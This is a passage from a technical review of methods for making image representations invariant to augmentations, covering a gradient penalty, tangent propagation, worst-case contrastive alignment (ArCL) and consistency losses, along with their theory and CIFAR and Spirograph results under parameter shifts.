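$$\hat V = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{2L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[\nabla_\alpha F(\alpha_i,\beta_i,x_i,e_i)\cdot(\alpha'_{ij}-\alpha_i)\big]^2,$$

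and the full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{LK}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\big[\nabla_\alpha F(\alpha_i,\beta_i,x_i,e_i)\cdot(\alpha'_{ij}-\alpha_i)\big]^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the InfoNCE loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The added term equals $2\lambda\hat V$.

As in the measurement of $V$, the random signs give the trace of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ on average. Penalising the trace directly would require the derivatives of all 2,048 coordinates, while one backward pass gives the derivatives of only one scalar. Suppose a representation has two coordinates, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. The signs $(1,1)$ give $e^\top\Sigma e = a+b+2c$, and the signs $(1,-1)$ give $a+b-2c$, so the average is the trace, $a+b$. The same holds in any number of dimensions, because $\mathbb{E}[e_ie_j]$ is 1 for $i=j$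 and 0 otherwise. If $e$ were fixed, the penalty would not limit variation in any direction at right angles to it. Normally distributed entries would also give the right average, but with more noise, because $e_i^2$ would vary from draw to draw.

Averaging over $\alpha'$ shows how the penalty weights slopes in different places. For a single parameter, uniform with centre $\mu_\alpha$ and half-width $r$,

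$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha'}\big[(\alpha'-\alpha)^2\big] = \frac{r^2}{3} + (\alpha-\mu_\alpha)^2.$$

This weight is $r^2/3$ at the centre of the range and $4r^2/3$ at either end, so a given slope adds four times as much to the penalty at the ends as at the centre. This suits parameter shifts, because slightly widening the range adds values just past its ends. The weight also grows with the square of the range's width. On CIFAR, the brightness factor covers a range four times as wide as the hue parameter, so a given slope in brightness counts sixteen times as much as the same slope in hue.

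The approximation is exact when $F$ is linear in $\alpha$ but can be poor when $F$ is curved. If $F = c\alpha^2$ and $\alpha$ is uniform on $(-r, r)$, the approximation gives a variance of $28c^2r^4/45$, seven times the true value of $4c^2r^4/45$. Foster and colleagues measured invariance after training with the slower estimator, which uses real sample variances, so their reported variances do not depend on the approximation.

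### Tangent propagation

Penalising derivatives along known transformations is an old idea. Foster and colleagues trace it to tangent propagation, which Simard and colleagues described in 1998. *Semi-supervised Learning with GANs* (2017) writes the penalty for a classifier $c$ as

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{v\in T_{x_i}}\|J_c(x_i)\,v\|^2,$$

where $T_{x_i}$ is a set of tangent vectors at the training image $x_i$. For a rotation, the tangent vector contains the rate at which every pixel changes as the image begins to turn. Multiplying by the matrix of derivatives $J_c$ gives the rate at which the classifier's outputs begin to change.

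*Invariant backpropagation* (2015) describes how tangent propagation sends a tangent vector through a linearised copy of the network, and names the amount of computation required as the method's main drawback. Its example uses five transformations (two translations, two scalings and a rotation), each with its own tangent vector. For their penalty, Foster and colleagues instead differentiate one random projection of the output, which gives the slopes for all transformation parameters in one backward pass but introduces some noise from $e$.

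The larger difference is that tangent propagation measures the slope only at the untransformed image, which is $\alpha = 0$ for a rotation and a factor of 1 for brightness, while Foster and colleagues measure it at random values of $\alpha$ across the training distribution. For $F = c\alpha^2$ the slope at zero is zero, so the tangent penalty is zero however large $c$ is, even though the representation changes as soon as $\alpha$ moves away from zero. Foster and colleagues' penalty would detect this change. It also works on Spirograph, which has no untransformed drawing at which to take a tangent.

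*A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the tangent penalty as an approximation to a penalty on the most harmful deformation, valid when deformations are small. For wide parameter ranges, the slope at one point poorly predicts both the average and the largest change.

When the transformations form a group, applying tangent propagation to randomly transformed copies of each image brings it closer to the gradient penalty. Turning an image by $\alpha+\varepsilon$ is the same as turning it by $\alpha$ and then by $\varepsilon$, so for rotations both methods would measure the same slopes, though with different weights. *Lie Group Symmetry Discovery and Enforcement Using Vector Fields* (2025) builds on the infinitesimal generators of continuous groups, which give the direction of an infinitesimally small transformation at every point. If the slope along such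 a direction is zero at every image on an orbit, the function is constant on the whole orbit, because any large rotation is a succession of small ones. Training on rotations within ±15° does not guarantee that the function is constant on the whole orbit.

Rotations and translations bring a further complication, because the program has to interpolate between pixels. Bounja and Sakat (2026), in *Tangent incompleteness under coupled image transformations*, analyse bilinear interpolation, the usual method. Suppose that a pixel has value $x_0$ and its left and right neighbours have values $x_-$ and $x_+$. Sampling the image at a horizontal distance $t$ from the pixel, with $|t|<1$, changes the value by

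$$\frac{t}{2}(x_+-x_-) + \frac{|t|}{2}(x_+-2x_0+x_-).$$

The second term has a kink at $t=0$, so no linear tangent can represent it, even though it is as large as the first term for small $t$. Bounja and Sakat give a three-pixel example in which two interpolated responses share the tangent $0.1t$, but one also contains $-0.2|t|$. When $t$ is uniform on $(-1,1)$, a decision that starts with a margin of 0.12 never flips under the purely linear response, but flips 30% of the time with the extra term.

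Colour distortion involves no interpolation, so the kink does not affect Foster and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, but it would matter to anyone extending the penalty to rotations or crops. Random values of $\alpha$ would then have an advantage over the untransformed image, because the sampling points would almost never fall exactly on the pixel grid.

### Results without a shift

Foster and colleagues trained each encoder with and without the penalty, keeping everything else the same. The CIFAR encoders trained for 1,000 epochs and the Spirograph encoders for 50, both with batches of 512 images and a temperature of 0.5. The penalty used $L = 100$ draws per image, with $\lambda = 0.1$ on CIFAR and 0.01 on Spirograph. A cap on the penalty kept the start of training stable. The penalty has no gradient while it is above the cap, so it took effect only after about one epoch.

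The penalty made the representations far less dependent on $\alpha$. On Spirograph, conditional variance fell from 0.789 to 0.0016, which raises the average cosine similarity between two drawings with the same factors from 0.21 to 0.998. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it also fell steeply, though Foster and colleagues give those values only in plots. Predicting $\alpha$ from the representation by linear regression stopped working on all three datasets:

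| Dataset | Error without penalty | Error with penalty | Error of a constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0353 | 0.0415 | 0.0408 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0357 | 0.0417 | 0.0408 |
| Spirograph | 0.0751 | 0.0808 | 0.0806 |

These numbers are only worth having if the representation still works for the task. On Spirograph it worked better than before. The mean squared errors of the four regressions, averaged over three training runs, were:

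| Factor | Without penalty | With penalty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $m$, size of the curve | 0.000677 | 0.000507 | 25% |
| $b$, radius of the wheel | 0.01125 | 0.00736 | 35% |
| $\sigma$, blur | 0.0000914 | 0.0000527 | 42% |
| $f_r$, red in the foreground | 0.0000232 | 0.0000028 | 88% |

The improvement for $m$ is the least certain of the four, at a little over three standard errors of the difference. The red value improved most in relative terms, possibly because five of the six penalised parameters are colours that a linear regression could confuse with it. Nearly all of the absolute improvement, however, comes from $b$. The penalty reduced the share of variance in $b$ that the regression leaves unexplained from 13.5% to 8.8%.

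Foster and colleagues fitted linear classifiers on CIFAR with varying fractions of the training labels, and the penalised encoders were more accurate at every fraction. Their best accuracies, 94.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.1% on CIFAR-100, combine the penalty with feature averaging at test time, so they overstate the penalty's own effect. For comparison, the published CIFAR-10 figures were 94.0% for SimCLR and 95.1% for the same architecture trained with labels.

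The gains were larger on Spirograph than on CIFAR. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because the penalty covered every transformation on Spirograph but only the colour adjustments on CIFAR. That is plausible, but the two experiments also differ in encoder, task and length of training. An experiment that penalised only some of the Spirograph parameters would test the explanation more directly.

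Foster and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ on Spirograph. Conditional variance kept falling as $\lambda$ rose, but the total error on the four factors was lowest near $\lambda = 0.001$ and then increased slightly. More invariance was not always better for the task, even though all the penalised parameters were irrelevant to it. A wide range of values worked well, including the 0.01 used in the main experiments, ten times the best value. The sweep used unshifted data, so the best $\lambda$ under a shift could be higher or lower.

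Training took at most twice as long with the penalty, whereas the direct estimate would have required a hundred times as many encoder passes. The penalty adds no computation when the encoder is used after training.

### Results under shifted parameters

Foster and colleagues plotted the shift results as curves, with error bars of one standard error from three runs. They report that on CIFAR-10 the penalised encoders were more accurate than the plain ones when colour distortion was stronger at test time than in training ($S$ above 0.5). The results on CIFAR-100 were broadly similar, with the penalised encoders more accurate across a range of test distributions.

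On Spirograph, the main comparisons shift the mean of the pen distance $h$ and widen the range of the background colours. Foster and colleagues highlight the background result, where the penalised encoders tolerated more distortion. The background shift is also the harder test, because far fewer of its draws fall within the training range.

The penalised encoders had part of this advantage before any shift. Their four Spirograph errors sum to 0.0079 without a shift, against 0.0120 for the plain encoders, so a shift that added the same amount to both sums would leave the penalised curve 0.0041 lower throughout. Only a gap that widens with the shift would be evidence of added robustness. Foster and colleagues do not tabulate the gap, and their statement that the penalised encoders do better at high $S$ would be true even if the gap stayed constant.

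A gap that held steady as $S$ rose would still mean that the penalty helps outside the trained range, even though both encoders lost the same number of points. If the penalty helped only when all four colour parameters were inside their trained ranges, the gap would shrink roughly in line with the share of such draws, to about 20% of its original size at $S = 0.75$ and 6% at $S = 1$ if every test image was adjusted. Whether the penalised encoder is better outside the range therefore needs to be checked separately from whether it loses fewer points as $S$ rises.

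The published results support the claim about performance outside the range, at least for moderate colour shifts. The evidence for a smaller loss is strongest on Spirograph, because Foster and colleagues describe the background result in terms of how much distortion the encoders tolerate. Even there, the conclusion could depend on whether we compare the errors by difference or by ratio.

On CIFAR, Foster and colleagues shifted only colour, to isolate the transformations that the penalty targets, which do not include crops, flips or random conversion to greyscale. The tests therefore do not show how a penalised encoder handles tighter crops than it was trained on. The penalty could in principle be extended to crops, since their position and size are continuous, provided that the resampling is differentiable.

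### When a small slope is enough

A case with one parameter shows why the penalty can help outside the trained range, and why it may not. Let $\alpha$ be uniform on $(-r, r)$ during training, and suppose that the projection of the representation is linear, $F = c\alpha$. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \frac{c^2r^2}{3}.$$

Doubling the range from $r$ to $2r$ at test time quadruples the variance, whatever the slope $c$, but the absolute increase, $c^2r^2$, depends on the slope. With $r = 1$, the variance rises from 0.333 to 1.333 for an encoder with $c = 1$, and from 0.0033 to 0.0133 for one with $c = 0.1$. Only the first increase is likely to degrade a probe's performance much.

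A mean shift moves the average of $F$ by $cS$ without changing the variance. If a fixed probe gives $F$ the weight $w$, its predictions all move by $wcS$, which adds $w^2c^2S^2$ to the squared error of a probe that had no average error before the shift. Reducing the slope $c$ tenfold shrinks that term a hundredfold, provided $w$ stays the same. If training also brought the representations of different images ten times closer together, the probe would need weights ten times larger to separate them, and the gain would disappear. The slope therefore has to fall relative to the differences between images that matter for the task.

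Now let $F$ be flat inside the trained range and steep outside it:

$$F(\alpha) = \begin{cases}0 & |\alpha|\le r,\\ k(|\alpha|-r) & |\alpha|>r.\end{cases}$$

The gradient penalty is zero for any $k$, because training never draws a value of $\alpha$ where the slope is not zero. When the range doubles, half the draws land on the steep parts and the variance becomes $\tfrac{5}{48}k^2r^2$. The table compares the three cases for $r = 1$:

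| Response | Variance in the trained range | Variance in the doubled range |
|---|---|---|
| $F = \alpha$ | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| $F = 0.1\alpha$ | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |
| flat inside, slope 5 outside | 0 | 2.60 |

The last encoder is the most invariant of the three by every measurement inside the trained range, yet it is the most variable after the shift. It becomes more variable than the encoder with slope 1 once $k$ exceeds about 3.6. The shape of its response is not unusual. A ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, outputs zero up to a threshold and rises linearly beyond it, so two ReLUs with thresholds at the edges of the trained range would produce exactly this response.

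The loss does not rule this out, so experiments have to show whether real encoders behave more like the second row or the third. The penalised encoders do better at high colour strength, which suggests that their slopes do not usually jump at the edge, or at least not by enough to cancel the benefit. Weighting slopes near the edges more heavily may help, since a network that changes gradually would need some distance to become steep again. But the evidence covers only colour distortion on CIFAR and a few drawing parameters on Spirograph, and a network could behave differently for rotation or scale.

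Even inside the trained range, the penalty also misses changes in the length of the representation vector, because it applies only after normalisation. For example, a ReLU network without constant terms doubles its output when all pixel values double. The direction of the vector stays the same, so the penalty is zero, but the prediction of a linear regression on the unnormalised representation could be far off. Real encoders have constant terms, and clipping limits the brightest pixels, so the scaling would be less exact in practice. An experimenter could check for this effect by measuring the variance of the length.

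### Later work on related penalties

No independent replication of these shift results seems to have appeared by October 2026. Replicating them would not be hard, since Foster and colleagues released their code and the Spirograph encoders need only 50 epochs of training. The most useful additions would be a table of the errors at each shift and separate scores for images inside and outside the trained range.

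*Twincher* (2026) proposes a related penalty as part of a representation-learning method for AI systems that act in the physical world. It penalises a representation's sensitivity in directions irrelevant to the quantities it should capture. The paper groups its method with tangent propagation, contractive autoencoders (which penalise the encoder's derivatives in all input directions) and a method that estimates such derivatives with random projections. Foster and colleagues' penalty combines two of these ideas by using known transformation directions at the input and a random projection at the output.

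*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) concentrates its penalty on the latent dimensions that align with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. It also penalises curvature, so its classifier uses a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere. A curvature term like this would discourage bends in the response to $\alpha$ only where there is training data, so it would not rule out the flat-then-steep case either.

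*LieAugmenter* (2025) instead learns which augmentations to apply while it trains the predictor. It includes a theoretical result relating approximate equivariance to the stability of predictions under a transformation shift, in which the test data come from applying a group element to both the inputs and the labels. That setting is close to a shift in the mean rotation angle, but it does not cover colour distortion as Foster and colleagues implemented it, because clipping destroys pixel values that no group element can restore.

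## Average alignment and worst-case alignment

The gradient penalty and the conditional variance are both averages over the training distribution of $\alpha$. Either can be close to zero while the representation changes a lot at a few values that are rare in training, and a parameter shift can make those values common. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained their encoder on the least similar pair of copies instead of a random pair, a method they call augmentation-robust contrastive learning (ArCL).

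### What the contrastive bound covers

Zhao and colleagues assume that every representation has length 1. They split the contrastive loss into a term that keeps different images apart and an alignment term,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\alpha,\alpha'\sim p_{\text{train}}}\,\|f(t(x,\alpha)) - f(t(x,\alpha'))\|^2.$$

This is twice the conditional variance $V$, provided that $\alpha$ includes every random choice in the augmentation.

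Their Theorem 3.2 bounds the error of a linear classifier in terms of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ and a measure of how well the transformations connect images of the same class. Suppose that each class has a core containing at least a share $\sigma$ of its images, and that any two images in the core have transformed copies within a distance $\delta$ of each other. Two photographs of black cats, for example, might become nearly identical when cropped to a patch of fur. If $L$ limits how fast the encoder's output can change with its input, then

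$$R(f;\,p_{\text{train}}) \le \frac{c}{\gamma}\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}^{1/4} + \tau\Big), \qquad \tau = 4\Big[1-\sigma\Big(1-\frac{L\delta}{4}\Big)\Big].$$

Here $R$ is the squared error of the best linear classifier on augmented training images, $c$ is a constant, and $\gamma$ is larger when the average representations of different classes are closer to orthogonal. The theorem requires $\gamma > 0$, which requires $\tau < 1$ and hence $\sigma > 3/4$, so the transformations have to connect more than three quarters of every class. Because of the fourth root, alignment has to improve sixteenfold to halve the first term.

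*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) relies on the same mechanism. If transformed copies of different images in a class overlap, pulling each image's copies together also pulls the class together. The paper derives upper and lower bounds from this overlap and concludes that augmentation has to be strong enough to make copies of different images in the same class overlap.

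Theorem 3.2 covers only images whose parameters follow the training distribution. Zhao and colleagues argue in words that the encoder should also do well on nearby distributions, and a standard inequality makes this precise. Let $T$ be the total variation distance between $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{test}}$, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of parameter values. If the loss never exceeds $M$, then

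$$R(f;\,p_{\text{test}}) \le R(f;\,p_{\text{train}}) + M\,T.$$

For the uniform mean shifts and widenings described earlier, $T$ equals the share of test draws outside the trained range. When that share reaches 1, the bound is useless because the loss cannot exceed $M$ anyway.

### A small average with a large exception

Zhao and colleagues use a two-dimensional example, their Proposition 4.1, to show that good average alignment does not guarantee similar performance at different parameter values. The coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, and the label is 1 if $x_1 \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The augmentation multiplies $x_2$ by a standard normal $\alpha$, so an ideal encoder would ignore $x_2$. Take instead

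$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2}\,x_2.$$

The $x_1$ terms cancel when two copies of the same point are compared, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\mathbb{E}[x_2^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(\alpha-\alpha')^2] = \frac{\varepsilon}{4}\cdot 1\cdot 2 = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

This can be as small as one likes. Now fix $\alpha$ and classify by the sign of $f$. The classifier is wrong with probability

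$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{|\alpha|\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{2}.$$

Zhao and colleagues compare two values of $\alpha$. The error is 0 at $\alpha = 0$ and 25% at $\alpha = 2/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, no matter how small $\varepsilon$ is.

However, the harmful value of $\alpha$ moves further into the tail as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the alignment loss is 0.005 and the harmful value is 20, which is twenty standard deviations from the mean. The probability of drawing a value that extreme in training is below $10^{-88}$. The error never exceeds 3.2% for $\alpha$ between −2 and 2, which covers 95% of draws. The example is therefore better evidence of the possible effect of a large mean shift than of errors at the parameters drawn in training.

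A representation can also fail within the trained range, even when its average alignment loss is low. Suppose that one coordinate equals 1 for 1% of the augmentation parameter values in that range and 0 for the rest, while all other coordinates stay constant. This coordinate contributes $2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.0198$ to the alignment loss, but the worst pair has a squared distance of 1. If all test parameters came from that 1%, a fixed probe that relied on this coordinate could fail on most images.

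### Training on the least similar pair

ArCL replaces the average over pairs with a maximum. The ideal loss would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sup_{\alpha,\alpha'\in\Lambda}\|f(t(x,\alpha))-f(t(x,\alpha'))\|^2,$$

where $\Lambda$ is the set of parameters available in training. Nobody can compute this supremum for a continuous range, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it by sampling. When ArCL is added to SimCLR, a training step runs as follows. Draw $m$ transformed copies of each image, called views, and pass each through the encoder $f$ and the projection network $g$. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of views of the same image, and use the lowest one as the positive similarity in the contrastive loss. Take the comparisons with other images from the first two views of each, then update $f$ and $g$. With $m = 2$ there is only one pair to choose, as in SimCLR, while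 eight views give 28 pairs and need four times as many forward passes.

In the example with the 1% defect, a random pair contains exactly one defective copy with probability 1.98%. A set of eight views contains both defective and sound copies with probability 7.7%, so choosing the worst pair penalises the defect about four times as heavily. Averaging over all 28 pairs would leave the expected penalty at 0.0198, the same as for a single random pair.

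Some of this extra pressure comes from weighting alignment more heavily overall, rather than from rare values. In Proposition 4.1 the representation is linear in $\alpha$, and taking the worst pair of eight views raises the expected squared difference $(\alpha-\alpha')^2$ from 2 to about 8.8. For that encoder, ArCL has the same effect as multiplying the alignment term by 4.4. Comparing ArCL with SimCLR at a higher alignment weight would show how much of ArCL's benefit comes from the added weight.

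ArCL also compares projected vectors, so $g$ can still hide variation in the encoder's output, whereas the theorems describe $f$ without a projection network.

Later methods select views in similar ways. *Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) describes Hard View Pretraining, which draws $N$ views of each image and trains on the pair with the highest loss. *ActiveAugment* (2026) favours informative views over random ones in supervised contrastive learning, where images with the same label also form positive pairs. Both methods choose only among transformations the user has allowed, so neither searches for difficult parameters outside the trained range.

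Another option is to optimise the distribution of perturbations instead of picking individual copies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* treats random augmentation as the special case in which this distribution is fixed, and reports larger gains from optimising it. If any distribution on $\Lambda$ is allowed, the optimisation puts all the probability on the most harmful values, which is equivalent to worst-case training. Limiting how far the distribution may move from $p_{\text{train}}$ gives an objective between the average and the maximum.

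### What a small worst case guarantees

Let $R(h,\alpha)$ be the squared error of a linear classifier $h$ on images transformed with parameter $\alpha$. Theorem 5.1 limits how much this error can vary within the trained range:

$$\sup_{\alpha,\alpha'\in\Lambda}|R(h,\alpha)-R(h,\alpha')| \le C\,\|h\|\,\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues state the bound without the square root. Their proof first bounds the difference in error by the average distance between representations, then replaces that distance with its square. This step fails for distances below 1, where the square is smaller than the distance. The version with the root follows from the rest of the proof, but it is weaker when $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}$ is small. At $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = 0.01$, for example, the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

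The theorem's second part concerns a probe fitted at one parameter value and used at another. If $h_\alpha$ is the best classifier at $\alpha$, then, with the same correction,

$$|R(h_\alpha,\alpha')-R(h_{\alpha'},\alpha')| \le 2C\big(\|h_\alpha\|+\|h_{\alpha'}\|\big)\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}}}.$$

The left-hand side is the price of keeping a fixed probe instead of refitting it.

Worst-case alignment thus gives a stronger guarantee against reweighting than average alignment does. If every test image were rotated by exactly 12°, the ratio of test density to training density would be infinite, so average alignment would give no bound. Theorem 5.1 would still apply because 12° lies in the trained range, but it applies only within that range. The encoder from the previous section that was flat inside the trained range and steep outside has $\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} = 0$, yet the theorem doesn't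 limit its error immediately outside that range.

Theorem 5.2 deals with the gap between the true supremum and the sampled maximum. It assumes that the parameters fill a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, with training density at least $c_p$ everywhere in the ball. For $n$ training images and $m$ views, with probability at least $1-2\eta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AR}} \le \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{AR}} + 2\mathcal{C}_n + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{n}} + L\,L_t\left(\frac{\log(2n/\eta)}{c_p\,m}\right)^{1/d}.$$

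The first term on the right is the largest squared distance between any two of the $m$ copies, averaged over training images. $\mathcal{C}_n$ measures how flexible the class of encoders is, and $L$ and $L_t$ limit how fast the outputs of the encoder and the transformations can change.

With four colour parameters, halving the last term takes sixteen times as many views. For 50,000 images, $\eta = 0.05$ and a uniform distribution, the bracket raised to the power $1/4$ is about 1.7 for eight views. This is roughly the distance from the worst parameter to the nearest one drawn, and it exceeds the radius of the ball. Reducing it to 0.1 would take well over 100,000 views. The theorem explains why more views should help, but it guarantees almost nothing about an encoder trained with eight.

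### Accuracy on modified CIFAR images

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet18 encoders on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs with SimCLR's usual crops, flips, colour distortion and greyscale conversion. They then applied subsets of these transformations to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, such as crops only or greyscale with colour distortion, and fitted a new linear probe on each modified dataset.

Cropping reduced accuracy the most. The table gives the results for encoders trained with a batch size of 512. Accuracy is in per cent, and drops are in percentage points. "Average of 4 views" is a control in which the loss uses the mean similarity over all pairs of the four views.

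| Encoder | CIFAR-10, unmodified | CIFAR-10, cropped | Drop | CIFAR-100, unmodified | CIFAR-100, cropped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 88.81 | 86.27 | 2.54 | 53.12 | 48.09 | 5.03 |
| Average of 4 views | 89.97 | 86.34 | 3.63 | 53.21 | 48.77 | 4.44 |
| ArCL, 4 views | 90.20 | 88.06 | 2.14 | 54.20 | 50.16 | 4.04 |
| ArCL, 6 views | 90.69 | 89.54 | 1.15 | 55.60 | 50.57 | 5.03 |
| ArCL, 8 views | 90.84 | 88.96 | 1.88 | 55.96 | 50.85 | 5.11 |

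Every ArCL encoder was more accurate than SimCLR on all four datasets, but ArCL did not always reduce the drop in accuracy on modified images. On CIFAR-10, eight views reduced the drop from 2.54 to 1.88 points, but on CIFAR-100 it rose from 5.03 to 5.11. With greyscale and colour distortion together, the drop on CIFAR-100 grew from 1.59 points for SimCLR to 2.75 for eight views. ArCL's advantage was therefore sometimes smaller on the modified images than on the originals.

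The averaging control shows that the number of views does not fully explain the improvement. On cropped CIFAR-10, averaging over four views gained 0.07 points over SimCLR, while choosing the worst pair gained 1.79. On unmodified CIFAR-10, however, averaging gave 1.16 of the 1.39 points gained. The tables have no error bars, but the averaging encoder scored 1.25 points lower on randomly flipped CIFAR-10 images than on the originals, even though training had included flips, which suggests that the noise is not negligible.

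The modifications in these experiments reuse the training transformations, and Zhao and colleagues describe no wider crops or stronger colours, so the experiments don't test a shift beyond the trained range. Refitting the probe also removes the fixed-probe error that the second part of Theorem 5.1 is about.

ArCL improved transfer to other kinds of images. Zhao and colleagues took an encoder trained on ImageNet with MoCo, a contrastive method that stores representations from earlier batches for comparison, and trained it for another 50 epochs. Average linear-probe accuracy on nine smaller datasets was 74.35% with four ArCL views, compared with 72.21% with ordinary MoCo training. Accuracy on ImageNet was slightly lower, at 69.80% compared with 70.64%.

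### Consistency terms in supervised training

Before ArCL, several groups had added similar terms to supervised training. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, used an average over pairs. They put several transformed copies of each CIFAR-10 image into the same batch and, at each layer of a convolutional network, penalised

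$$\frac{\text{mean squared distance between copies of the same image}}{\text{mean squared distance between all images in the batch}}.$$

The denominator serves the same purpose as the normalisation in the gradient penalty. The penalty made up a tenth of the loss, with the last layer weighted ten times as heavily as the first.

Hernández-García and colleagues measured invariance as 1 minus a similar ratio, so a score of 1 means that an image and its transformed copy have identical activations. Ordinary training with augmentation left the representations no more invariant than the raw pixels. With the penalty, invariance increased from layer to layer, except at the output layer. Accuracy was 92.2% with the penalty and 91.5% without it, and training with the penalty took about 10% longer. They halved the parameter ranges and tested at the ends of the halved ranges, so their measurements stayed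 inside the trained range.

For worst-case training, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, considered rotations up to 30° and translations up to 3 pixels in either direction. Their strictest training method draws ten transformed copies of an image and selects the copy $x'$ with the highest value of the loss or penalty. It then minimises

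$$\ell(f(x'),y) + \lambda\,D(f(x'),f(x)),$$

where $f$ here includes the classifier and $D$ measures the difference between the predictions for the transformed and original images. One choice of $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Yang and colleagues evaluated each test image on a grid of 775 combinations of angle and translation, and counted it as correct only if the network classified every version correctly. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs of a ResNet32.

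| Training | Untransformed image | All 775 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and small translations, no rotations | 92.11 | 9.52 |
| Random rotations and translations | 89.93 | 58.29 |
| Worst of ten | 91.76 | 71.17 |
| Random, with KL term | 89.47 | 73.22 |
| Worst of ten, with KL term | 90.41 | 77.47 |

Adding the KL consistency term to random augmentation raised accuracy on the grid by 14.9 points. Choosing the worst of ten copies without the term raised it by 12.9, and doing both raised it by 19.2. The term therefore helped at least as much as worst-case selection, and it needs only one random copy per image. Drawing twenty copies instead of ten made training about three times slower and raised accuracy by less than a point.

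Yang and colleagues also compared these methods with a network with built-in equivariance to quarter turns. Trained with random rotations, it reached 71.64% accuracy on the grid, lower than the ordinary network trained with random augmentation and the KL term. The researchers chose $\lambda$ using accuracy on the test grid, which favours the regularised methods a little, though those methods did better over a wide range of $\lambda$.

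Gradient search for harmful parameters worked poorly as a test. One regularised network had 88.15% accuracy against gradient search but only 77.72% on the grid. The gradient at one angle is evidently a poor guide to the worst angle in the range. For choosing training examples, though, gradient search did slightly better than taking the worst of ten.

Yang and colleagues prove that worst-case training need not reduce accuracy on untransformed images if data are unlimited and the label stays the same within each set of transformed images. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, adding the KL term to random augmentation raised accuracy on untransformed images from 93.97% to 96.23%. On CIFAR-10, the term slightly lowered this accuracy, as the table shows.

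Every network in the table was tested on the range it had trained on, except the one trained without rotations. An image counts as wrong if the network fails on any one of its 775 versions, so the unrotated network's fall from 92.11% to 9.52% does not measure the average loss under a parameter shift.

### Angles that worst-case training never saw

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, tested rotations outside the trained range. They trained ResNet34 networks on CIFAR-10 with clockwise rotations between 0° and 60°, and also tested them at 300°, 315°, 330° and 345°, which are anticlockwise rotations of 60° to 15°. Ordinary augmentation used only 0° and 60°. Worst-case augmentation chose the most harmful of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45° and 60° for each image. The consistency term was the squared distance between the class scores for the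 original and the rotated image.

The averages below, in per cent, come from their results at the individual angles.

| Training | Trained range (0° to 60°) | Unseen angles (300° to 345°) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 72.2 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary, with consistency term | 80.3 | 49.4 |
| Worst-case augmentation | 84.6 | 38.2 |
| Worst-case, with consistency term | 88.3 | 49.7 |

At the unseen angles, the consistency term added 10.0 points to ordinary augmentation and 11.5 to worst-case augmentation. Choosing the worst angle made almost no difference there, with a loss of 1.2 points without the term and a gain of 0.3 with it. Inside the trained range, worst-case augmentation was clearly better, although some of that advantage must come from training on five angles instead of two.

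Even the best method's accuracy fell steeply at the edge of the training range, from 88.7% at 15° clockwise to 67.7% at 15° anticlockwise and 48.5% at 30° anticlockwise. An equivariant network designed for such transformations averaged 56.5% at the four unseen angles, more than any of the augmentation methods, though its accuracy between 0° and 60° was much lower.

Wang and colleagues also measured invariance directly. For each class they made $t$ transformed copies of every image, retrieved the $t$ nearest neighbours of each copy according to the network's outputs, and computed the share that came from the same original. The score ranges from $1/t$ to 1.

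A second set of experiments used a smaller ResNet18 without the usual aids to accuracy. For CIFAR-10 rotations, worst-case augmentation with the consistency term raised the invariance score on the trained angles from 0.50 without augmentation to 0.92, which is nearly complete invariance by this measure. Accuracy at each image's worst trained angle rose from 8.7% to 64.9%. But average accuracy at 330° and 345°, just outside the trained angles, did not improve, going from 46.3% to 46.1%.

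Removing fine texture by discarding high frequencies gave a different result. The networks trained on images filtered at radii of 12, 10, 8 and 6, where a smaller radius removes more detail, and were tested at radii of 5 and 4. Accuracy at these unseen radii rose from 30.8% without augmentation to 55.8% with ordinary augmentation and 58.9% with worst-case augmentation and the consistency term. Training may have carried over for filtering but not for rotation because the test radii continue the trained sequence, while the unseen rotations turn the image in the opposite direction from the trained ones.

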